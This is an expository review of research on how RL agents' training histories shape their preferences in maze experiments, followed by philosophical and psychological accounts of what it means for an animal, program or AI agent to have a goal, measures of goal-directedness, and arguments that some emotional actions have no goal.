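In an experiment published in May 2026, Brown and Young aimed to use an agent's training history to predict what it would do in situations where training had not settled how it should act. The agents moved around eight-by-eight mazes, got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached an object. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

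Each goal object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and each of the 12 agents with one stage of training had a different combination as its goal. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which produced the 96 agents with two stages of training. They used these 108 agents to study preferences. To build their predictive model, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298. The 24 test objects included one colour and two shapes that had not been goals in any agent's training.

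The scores that summarise each agent's choices come from the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If V is an object's score, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

This assumes that an agent that usually picks a cross over a ring and a ring over a diamond will pick the cross over the diamond even more reliably. No set of scores would fit an agent whose choices were circular. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The accuracy of 89.73% is an average over all 298 agents and excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

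The average score of all objects with a given feature measured how much an agent was drawn to that feature. The cross shape had the strongest influence on what agents pursued later, and black had the weakest. The maze walls were also black, and agents that had trained on black objects generalised by shape rather than colour.

To measure how far the effects of early training lasted, Brown and Young compared agents that had met a feature only in the first stage with agents whose training was the same except that another feature replaced it. The first group scored objects with that feature much higher. Early training could also obstruct later learning. For example, an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross ended up much less drawn to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, while its attraction to red had grown. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the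 final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they shared none.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The ten numbers form a second list, w. A table S, the saliency matrix, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects the others. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent's probability of reaching it under the model is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

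Training then increases

J = σ(v) + τ h(σ(v))

The first term is the probability of reaching the goal object. The function h is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. A larger τ means a less reliable agent. The slope of J with respect to v is

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v))

which is zero when v = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the value of the goal object until it reaches 1/τ and then stops. Because every step changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, one can calculate the end point directly:

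w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the object's value still has to rise, and the rest of the formula divides this rise among its features.

Suppose that S is the identity matrix, so all features gain value equally fast and gains in one feature don't spill over to others. Suppose also that w starts at zero and 1/τ = 2. The agent first trains on a red cross. Its value has to rise from 0 to 2, and the two features share the increase equally, so each gets 1. The agent then trains on a blue cross, which already has a value of 1 because it is a cross. Its value has to rise by only 1, so cross and blue each gain 0.5.

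| Stage | Cross | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the blue cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

This agent has never trained on diamonds, so in a maze with a red diamond and a blue diamond, the red one has a value of 1 and the blue one a value of 0.5. In episodes where it reaches one of them, the agent picks red with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%, even though it trained on blue last.

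This happens because the two goals had a feature in common. If the first goal had been a red ring, the blue cross would have started the second stage with no value, and blue's value would have risen to 1, the same as red's. An agent trained only on the blue cross would prefer the blue diamond by about 73% to 27%. Brown and Young compare their model to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

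The example simplifies the real fit. In the real fit, shapes generally gain value faster than colours, τ is 0.698, and all ten numbers start slightly below zero. Brown and Young trained no agents on a blue object in the second stage because they expected the results to mirror those for red. They did use a blue cross followed by a red one, and for that sequence the fitted values give blue, the first colour, an even larger lead among diamonds, about 69% to 31%.

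The full model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with 0 as a perfect score. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368, while the model's error was 0.151. The lowest possible error for any model that adds up the values of separate features was 0.125, so the model achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. It also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

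A simpler version of the model that used only the last training stage did much worse than the full model, with an error of 0.204. Another version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. What an agent has trained on therefore matters a great deal, but the order adds little on average, though it can be important when goals share a feature.

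In 87.71% of the clear cases, the model correctly named the object that the agent reached more often. This fell to 79.03% on a stricter measure, in which Brown and Young ignored episodes where the agent reached neither object. Some of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything at all.

These results come from toy mazes, one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects made by combining colours with shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. They trained each agent with a single random seed, arguing that having so many similar training histories serves much the same purpose as repeated runs. That is reasonable for the averages but less so for any particular agent, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek could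 reverse an agent's preference by changing only the seed.

The preference for shape over colour may not hold in other environments either. Brown and Young attribute it to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, but the agents that preferred the yellow gem to the red line had convolutional networks too. Image resolution may explain the difference. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to make out a cross or a ring. In the largest mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, a square was less than three pixels wide, so the agent could see little of an object's shape.

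## What it takes to have a goal

Whether the agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments have goals depends partly on what a goal is, and philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have given four main answers. A goal may be something we attribute to a system because doing so helps us predict it. It may be a state that plays a certain role, whatever the state is made of, or an outcome that the system represents and plans towards. Psychologists who study animals use experiments, and count behaviour as goal-directed if it changes in the right way when its outcome changes.

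Three systems help to compare these answers: a thermostat that turns on a heater when the room falls below 20 degrees, a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food, and a program that plays good chess.

### Goals that help us predict

Daniel Dennett held that we can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation. He called the third approach the intentional stance. On his view, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the stance as a level of explanation we can turn to when a system is too complex for the other two.

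The chess program fits this view best. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its code, but an opponent who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Assuming that the rat wants food also lets us predict a good deal, such as that it will press less after a large meal. The thermostat is a borderline case, as it was for the agents-and-devices test, because assuming that it wants a warm room lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from the rule "heat below 20 degrees".

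People also see goals too readily. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, recalls a 1944 study in which people watched a film of moving geometric shapes and made up motives for them. He also describes Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have a few parts wired so that a light makes them move as if they had preferences. Hommel concludes that the goal is mainly in the observer's head, and that we need evidence that anything in the agent corresponds to it. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept much of this, because anyone who knows how the vehicles are wired can predict their movements without attributing preferences to them, so the attribution is no longer useful.

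### Goals as states with a role

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, and that this state is a desire. A belief, by contrast, has to fit the world. Smith explained the difference by what each state tends to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to make p true. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when they see an empty shelf, but someone who wants milk in the fridge still wants it and may go to the shop.

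This account doesn't require the holder to feel anything or to picture the outcome, so it applies to the chess program, which has some state that persists while the game is undecided and disposes it to make winning moves. It seems to apply to the thermostat too. The thermometer reading changes with the room, as a belief should. The dial stays at 20 when the room is at 15, and disposes the thermostat to warm the room. We could rule the thermostat out by requiring a desire to work together with many different beliefs, as the desire for milk does when the nearest shop is shut, but that would add to Smith's short formula.

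The rat raises a different problem, because the account defines what it is to desire p but we still need a way to find out what p is. The rat is in a state that disposes it to press the lever, but p could be "I have food" or "the lever is down". Both are false before the press, and in an ordinary session the press makes both true. The philosopher Isaac Wiegman uses a stricter criterion, on which the representation that selects the action must also determine what would satisfy it.

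### Goals as represented outcomes

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a trained policy plans towards "internally-represented goals", meaning some favoured set of outcomes, if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to those outcomes.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One represents the current state, another predicts how an action will change that state, and a third estimates the reward in a given state. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the rewards it expects along the way. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. The goals are explicit because engineers know which part of the system to examine.

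Explicit goals also make one danger of goal misgeneralisation easy to see. If PlaNet's reward model predicts the most reward for the wrong outcome, improving the model that predicts the effects of actions would make the agent better at planning for that outcome. A change that would normally help the agent generalise could therefore do harm.

A single neural network that maps observations directly to actions could have goals as well, if it has learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its parameters and activity. Ngo and colleagues call such goals implicit. They cite studies in which networks without a built-in planner developed something like planning, or learned to predict the effects of their actions in a simple car-racing game. They consider it an open question how far existing networks of this kind plan towards goals. Their argument is mainly about future systems, which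 they expect to do much more of this planning.

On this account, the thermostat has no goal because it never predicts what heating will do. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions has an explicit goal. A chess network that picks a move directly from the current position may have an implicit goal or none, and we can't tell which from strong play alone. Whether the rat has a goal depends on whether it presses the lever because it expects food or because the lever has become a cue for pressing.

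### Two tests from animal psychology

Hommel describes two criteria that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 for calling an animal's action goal-directed. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. Psychologists have an experiment to test each criterion.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal presses a lever because it wants the food. After the animal has learned to press for food, the experimenter makes the food worthless to it, either by feeding the animal until it is full or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. The experimenter then returns the lever but must withhold the food, because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the animal presses less from the start, it must be combining what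 it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food.

In the classic 1981 study, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then used illness to teach one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a second group an aversion to the free food. When the lever returned without any food, the first group pressed less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats had learned which food the lever produced, and the first group pressed less because it no longer wanted that food.

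A year later Adams found that this sensitivity could disappear. Some of his rats had made 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After the food was devalued, the 100-press group cut back, but the 500-press group pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that a cue that was present when the action was rewarded now triggers the action, whatever the outcome is worth.

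Other researchers have not always found habits after long training, so the number of presses probably does not determine whether a habit forms. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a heavily trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less affects the food it gets. Rats with only limited training also formed habits when the reward schedule weakened the link between how much they pressed and how much food they got. The same lever press can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

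Habits can also be fairly selective. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which different cues indicated which lever rats should press. After devaluation, the rats ate far fewer of the sugar pellets, but when tested without food they still chose the correct lever for each cue and pressed it as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with the aversion pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again. A cue can evidently control this kind of skill without any influence from the current value of the outcome.

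The other test breaks the link between action and outcome. The experimenter might start giving the rat food just as often whether or not it presses. A rat that presses to get food should then press less, even though it still wants the food. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of the neurophysiology of decisions, treats a change in behaviour after either manipulation as evidence of goal-directed control.

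*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a common way to define goal-directed and habitual systems in reinforcement learning terms. A goal-directed system is model-based, meaning that it uses a model of what its actions lead to and can recalculate their value when an outcome loses its worth. A habitual system is model-free, so it relies on values stored during training, which only further experience can change. However, Ngo and colleagues' implicit goals are a reason not to assume that a system is habitual just because it was trained without a model, since the network may still have learned one.

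The thermostat fails the test of breaking the link, because it keeps signalling for heat in a cold room after we unplug the heater. Devaluation is hard to apply to it, because we can only make warmth "worthless" by turning down the dial, which changes the rule itself. The searching chess program passes both tests in a sense. If a programmer changes its scores so that checkmate counts as a loss, or changes the moves that its simulated pieces can make, it will choose different moves without retraining. But editing a program is a more direct intervention than making a rat ill, and a chess network without search has no score to edit.

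Testing trained policies this way therefore takes some care, as a later section explains. For language-model agents, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests either setting the reward to zero in a separate phase or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Since 2024, AI researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on Dennett's view. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and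 so does one that always avoids it, because avoiding cheese is also a goal.

In an experiment on a small grid beside a cliff, a policy's score depended on which goal was tested. The researchers widened the target area from one square to four and measured the best policy each time. As the task became easier, the policy's score for reaching the target area fell. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

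Measures of this kind can confuse a weak goal with weak skills. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead asked how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat. Everitt and colleagues tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when this was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's accuracy would allow 17.5 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

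Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, and prompting one of them to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the scores themselves are now of limited interest.

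The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Training a model to give short answers might make it stop measuring early, which would lower its score even though it may be pursuing another goal effectively. As a check, Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements each model took, but they note that some models got stuck repeating the same output. A high count can therefore mean persistence or something closer to a habit.

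### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can look for goals in a system's behaviour or in its internal states.
2. What we find in behaviour depends on how we chose to model the agent, its surroundings and its possible goals.
3. Behaviour does not settle which of many similar goals the agent has.
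4. Internal states do not settle this either.
5. A measurement therefore tells us how well a model fits a system, and does not reveal a property of the system itself.

They start with odd cases to show how much the choice of model matters. If there is no cheese in the grid, or a stone replaces the mouse, random behaviour does as well as the best behaviour. They accept that technical changes could deal with such cases, and put more weight on a case with two mice, where the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The usual models assume a single agent. Models that allow for several need further assumptions about strategy and quickly become too large to compute.

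Similar goals are hard to tell apart even in a single mouse. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or be content to wait. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there is no general way to tell from behaviour whether the condition belongs there.

Identifying a system's goals by examining its internals is difficult too. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so what we learn from one may not help us recognise the goal in another. A goal may also depend partly on the system's environment. For example, a mouse could search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

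In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. The final step in their argument relies on Dennett. If goals are whatever helps us predict a system's behaviour, several different attributions can be equally valid as long as each predicts well in its own context.

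### How far the argument succeeds

The result does depend on a model, but most measurements require someone to decide what to measure. Once the researcher has fixed the possible outcomes and goals, the result can still go against the hypothesis, as it would have if the mouse had scored zero. The two-mouse case is a good reason to distrust present methods when agents respond to one another, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still be a fact about a system.

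Experiments can also separate many goals that look alike in ordinary behaviour. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less when they disliked the food it produced than when they disliked the other food, so they didn't want just any food. No series of tests will separate every pair of goals, but often we need only a coarse answer. For CoinRun, it would be enough to know whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

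The experiment with 1,000 networks is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks sorted points and did not act to bring anything about, so they probably had no goals to find. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the kind of classifier they used might have caused the failure. And a researcher who wants to know what one system represents doesn't need a code that works for every system.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that behaviour alone is not enough and combine it with evidence from inside a single model. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a target square in small mazes, which it was given as text maps. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map. The reconstructions were blurry, but they usually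 placed the model and the target close to their true positions.

The researchers could then check whether a wrong move made sense given the map the model apparently represented. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map of the maze rather than a lack of direction. But overall, the real map predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one. Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers did it across all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open problem.

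In the same study, the model sometimes behaved as if it had an urge. The researchers put a key in some mazes that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In a score for reaching the target, these detours would show up as a slight weakness in pursuing the goal, with no sign that one cue caused most of them.

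Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion also follows more easily on Dennett's view than on Ngo and colleagues'. If a goal is a represented outcome that the system uses to choose its actions, two descriptions can predict its behaviour equally well while only one is right about the mechanism. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that there may be no such representation. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, apparently without the mice explicitly representing the goal. This research seriously challenges the idea that every goal is a represented outcome. But because the evidence came from inside the mice's brains, it also shows that examining a system's internal workings can help to decide between accounts of what a goal is.

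Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Their argument is convincing against using a single number to measure how goal-directed a system is in general, but much less convincing against tests of whether a particular outcome guides a particular system.

### Where the four answers disagree

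All four answers connect a goal to an outcome and ask how the system would behave if circumstances were different. None of them requires the system to be conscious of its goal. They still give different verdicts on the same systems:

| System | Helps us predict | Plays the role of a desire | Represents and predicts an outcome | Passes the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Yes, on Smith's short formula | No | No |
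| Rat after moderate training | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Rat with a lever-pressing habit | Yes, until the food loses its value | Yes, but perhaps not a desire for food | Probably not when it presses | No |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we can edit its scores and rules |
| Chess network without search | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The rat with a habit is the closest of these to an agent with an urge. We would predict its behaviour well in an ordinary session by assuming that it wants food, but we would be wrong once the food had made it ill, because it would keep pressing the lever. We could keep Dennett's account by saying that the rat's goal is to press the lever, but the rule "press when the lever is there" predicts the same behaviour. Smith's account allows a desire to press, which would persist through devaluation just as the habit does. Only a represented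 outcome or the two tests would clearly distinguish this rat from one that presses for the food.

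## The argument that some motivated action has no goal

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people can also act without a goal because of an emotion. Someone might kick a door that won't shut, jump up and down for joy, or rumple a loved one's hair. Her other examples include gouging holes in a picture of someone one hates, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes.

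Hursthouse called such actions arational. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) sets out her three conditions: the person acts intentionally, does not act for a reason, and would not have acted this way without the emotion. Here, acting "for a reason" means acting as the standard Humean account describes, because one wants something and believes that the action will help to bring it about. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that the switch will provide it. Hursthouse accepted this account of someone who runs from a bull. But a person who jumps for joy may simply want to jump, without believing that jumping will achieve anything else.

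She considered two goals such a person might have: to express the emotion and to get pleasure. She allowed that people sometimes do rumple a child's hair to show affection, and in those cases the Humean account applies. Often, though, they have no such aim in mind.

These examples make a goal hard to find, but they do not prove there isn't one. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, points out that people can stretch the idea of a goal to cover even a thermostat. He also thinks earlier philosophers on Hursthouse's side never explained how a goal differs from other motivational states. Two of them wrote that fear works by producing flight and does not represent the goal of avoiding danger. Wiegman replies that the goal of avoiding danger would produce flight too.

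### What a goal has to do

His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a goal explains a stretch of behaviour, a single representation determines both which behaviour the agent selects and what would satisfy the agent's motivation.
2. In some emotions and appetites, the process that detects the trigger is separate from the process that drives behaviour, so what selects the behaviour can differ from what would satisfy the emotion.
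3. Unless the agent also represents how the two are connected, no goal explains the resulting behaviour as a whole.
4. The agent may still organise that behaviour, and this is enough to make it an action.
5. Some actions therefore have no goal.

Wiegman derives the first premise from Smith's account of desire as a state that the world has to fit. Smith also holds that someone with a goal has some idea of how to achieve it. Wiegman infers that if a goal explains an agent's behaviour, the agent must have selected that behaviour because of information that it would bring the goal closer. Someone who wants a cold beer will therefore walk to the fridge only if they think there is one in it.

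A goal also determines when behaviour stops, which should normally be once the agent registers that the outcome has occurred. Wiegman allows for exceptions, such as an agent who has evidence of success but fails to draw the conclusion, and for goals that nobody ever completes, such as staying fit.

The thermostat fails the first of these requirements because it never predicts what heating will do. A clothes dryer on a timer fails the second as well, since it runs for the set time whether or not the clothes are dry.

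### Separating the trigger from the action

The second premise rests on basic emotion theory, which holds that emotions such as fear and anger evolved in response to recurring problems, like escaping harm or competing for resources. Wiegman uses the term "relational aim" for the relation to the environment that an emotion evolved to maintain. The relational aim of fear, for example, might be to keep a safe distance from danger. This aim is a function of the emotion, much as keeping a room warm is the function of a thermostat, and a frightened animal need not have any idea of it.

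Each emotion has a mechanism that detects when something is wrong by comparing the situation with a reference signal, like the temperature setting on a thermostat. The reference signal only roughly matches the relational aim. For instance, people can feel afraid on the Grand Canyon skywalk because crude visual cues of height set off the mechanism even when there is no danger of falling. Learning can change what triggers an emotion, and people may not know what sets off their own fear or what would calm it.

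A second mechanism, the affect program, produces the response. Basic emotion theorists usually think of this response as a fixed package, such as a facial expression and a faster heartbeat, that is hard to interrupt once it starts. Wiegman argues that a fixed package could not save an animal from a predator, because the animal has to keep adjusting to the predator's movements, and a predictable escape would help the predator. In his model, the affect program instead sends an action tendency, a general command such as "get away" or "move against". The systems that plan and control movement turn this command into specific movements, while the detector keeps monitoring the situation.

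The detector may not pass on information about what triggered it. Wiegman suggests this could explain why someone who panics on an aeroplane feels driven to escape without any clear object to escape from. He calls emotions with this structure simple emotions. They can solve the problem they evolved for without any prediction of what the behaviour will achieve, as long as the built-in response works often enough.

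His main example is anger, which he thinks evolved to overcome obstacles or to deal with rivals. He draws on a theory that people track how much weight others give to their welfare. If a neighbour lets their dog foul your lawn and walks on, they save themselves a little trouble at your expense, which suggests that they give your welfare little weight. The reference signal is the consideration you expect from others, and anger starts when someone falls short of it. The action tendency is to move against whoever or whatever seems to be in the way. Anger therefore selects behaviour that moves against an obstacle, but it would be satisfied by a change in how someone treats you. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that the person you move against is the one whose attitude has to change.

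### Lashing out at the wrong person

Displaced aggression is aggression towards someone other than the person who provoked it. Wiegman's main evidence is an experiment on this that Pedersen and colleagues published in 2000. As he describes it, half the participants had to solve difficult anagrams and report their answers aloud over jarring music, while a frustrated voice kept telling them to speak up. The other half had easy anagrams, soft music and neutral reports on their progress.

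A research assistant who had not interrupted them then gave everyone another task. For half of each group, the assistant made some reading mistakes and politely told the participants that their performance was below average. For the rest, the assistant made no mistakes and told them their performance was average. Finally, the participants evaluated the assistant, believing their evaluations would affect the assistant's chances of a summer internship.

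Only participants who had experienced both the provocation and the assistant's small offence gave negative evaluations. The offence alone cannot explain the harshness, because it made almost no difference to participants who had not been provoked. Provoked participants who met the faultless assistant had the same opportunity to put someone down and didn't take it, so feeling small and wanting to raise their standing doesn't seem enough to explain the harshness either. On Wiegman's model, the provocation created a tendency to move against obstacles, and the assistant's mistakes and bad news then provided an obstacle.

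Wiegman suggests that an effusive apology from the experimenter might end the aggression, because it would signal that the experimenter now gave the participant's welfare more weight. Suppose the experimenter apologises, and the participant calms down and stops marking the assistant harshly, although the assistant has come to no harm. Now suppose instead that the assistant loses the internship because of the harsh evaluation. The participant has fully succeeded in moving against the assistant, but the anger may continue because the experimenter is as rude as before. In the first case, the behaviour stops because the detector no longer registers a problem, not because the behaviour has succeeded. A heater likewise stops without having succeeded when the sun warms the room and the thermostat turns it off.

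The experiment supports the claim that one person can cause anger and another can become its target. It does not show what would have ended the anger, because it stopped at the evaluation. Wiegman cites research on revenge and punishment for that part of the argument, but a direct test would be better. Researchers could provoke all the participants and have the assistant annoy them, then give some an apology from the experimenter and tell others that the assistant had lost the internship. If Wiegman is right, the participants who got the apology should be less aggressive afterwards.

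A more ordinary explanation of the result is that anger biased the participants' judgement. Scarantino and Nielsen note that emotions can affect how people perceive things and weigh evidence. A participant who was already angry may have taken the assistant's polite report as an insult and wanted to punish it. That would be a goal, though one based on a misjudgement. Wiegman says it is unclear why the angry participants would find the assistant offensive, and this bias is one possible reason. Bias is a less convincing explanation of why someone kicks a table after stubbing a toe on it.

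Wiegman mentions some evidence from primates that displaced aggression deters further attacks, so attacking the wrong target may have been useful in evolution. Even so, deterrence would be a function of the behaviour, and the angry animal need not have deterrence as a goal.

### Can we always find a desire?

In 1998 Smith replied to Hursthouse that she had overlooked an obvious belief and desire. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. The belief is unusual because the means and the end are the same. Grief explains why he has the desire. Smith admitted the account was "distinctly unsatisfying" if it left out the grief, but he held that the belief and desire are what make the rolling an action.

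Scarantino and Nielsen answer with the case of a widower who has a fetish for his wife's clothes and rolls in them without any grief. He has the same belief and desire as the grieving man, so these cannot explain what makes the grieving man's action emotional. This is true, but it weakens Smith's argument less than they suggest. Smith used the belief and desire to explain why the behaviour is an action, and both men could have a goal even if only one is grieving.

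Another of their cases, taken from the philosopher Craig DeLancey, is harder for Smith to explain. A man is enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter, and he keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If a desire to kill the dog explained the shooting, we would expect him to stop once it was dead. Smith could say that the man wanted to go on shooting, but then we would be choosing the desire to fit what he did.

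This is also Wiegman's main complaint about Smith's reply. If Smith can choose a new desire for each case, his account does not predict what an angry person will do. It would have to explain, for example, why anger made participants want to harm the assistant only when the assistant had annoyed them. If Smith says that anger always produces the same desire, he needs one that covers kicking doors, storming out of rooms and assaulting people. A desire to raise one's standing might explain some assaults, but it is an odd explanation for kicking a door. People lash out even when they know they will lose respect for it.

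Wiegman's own model partly has this problem too. "Moving against" an obstacle is a broad description, and storming out of a room looks more like moving away. To make firm predictions, his model needs an independent way of deciding which actions count as moving against an obstacle. Its advantage is that it also predicts what will end the anger, which researchers can test.

### Is the tendency itself a goal?

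Wiegman considers a better version of Smith's reply, on which the goal of every angry action is to move against whatever seems to be in the way. This would explain the experiment. The assistant became an obstacle by reporting a below-average performance, and only the provoked participants had the goal of moving against obstacles.

It also fits the flexibility of angry behaviour. In other experiments, people have shown aggression by making someone who dislikes spicy food eat hot sauce, or by giving another person electric shocks or blasts of noise. They could hardly use such varied methods without some idea of how each would affect the victim. Wiegman therefore concedes that the tendency selects actions according to their expected effects, which is his first requirement for a goal.

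He argues that it fails the second, because moving against someone does not reliably end the anger. He compares the angry act to a footstep. A person walking across rough ground has to aim each foot at a particular spot, but may have no destination. Similarly, an angry person can aim at hurting the assistant without having a goal that explains the whole episode of anger.

This reply works only if we ask about the whole episode. If we ask why a participant ticked the lowest box on the form, "to harm the assistant" seems a good answer, and the participant stops once the form is complete. Wiegman thinks calling this the person's goal is at best a poor explanation, because it leaves out what keeps the aggression going. But a defender of Smith can accept that anger as a whole has no goal and still say that each angry action has one. The argument is therefore more convincing about a pattern of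 behaviour over time than about the individual actions in it.

### Could the goal be unconscious?

Someone might say that the participants had a goal, such as getting more respect from the experimenter, without being aware of it. Wiegman agrees that people often miss the influence of their emotions. One of his examples is a parent who becomes more demanding of their children for a week and only later recognises their own anxiety about a decision at work.

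His definition of a goal doesn't mention awareness, so an unconscious goal would have to meet the same two requirements as a conscious one. If participants unconsciously wanted the experimenter's respect, we would expect them to have chosen actions that seemed likely to win it. Marking down a different person doesn't seem likely to win it. One could suppose they unconsciously believed that the evaluation would help, but we would need evidence for this belief beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain.

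Wiegman also rejects the view that the relational aim is an unconscious goal, even though the emotion tends to bring it about, because many bodily processes have functions that are not goals of the person. For example, our pupils contract to control how much light reaches the retina, but this is not our reason for doing anything. He adds that simple emotions can work without the machinery needed to represent such outcomes, and that life would hardly have started if every organism had needed to understand what survival requires. These arguments make it plausible that emotions can work without goals, but they don't show that human anger does.

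### Whether it is action at all

A defender of the Humean account could accept that these behaviours have no goal and conclude that they are not actions. In *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, Müller and Wong describe a common view on which an action is voluntary, conscious, done as a means to an end, and done in the light of something that seems to count in its favour. The involuntary drop in a sad person's voice is not an action, and neither is recoiling from a sudden noise. But people who jump for joy can control their movements and usually know what they are doing.

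Müller and Wong conclude that the requirement that motivated action have an end is too strict. Following the philosopher Bennett Helm, they argue that an action can have a point without being a means to anything. Jumping for joy is a way of celebrating, and we don't have to suppose that the person jumps to bring about a celebration. Such an action can still make sense as a response to something good.

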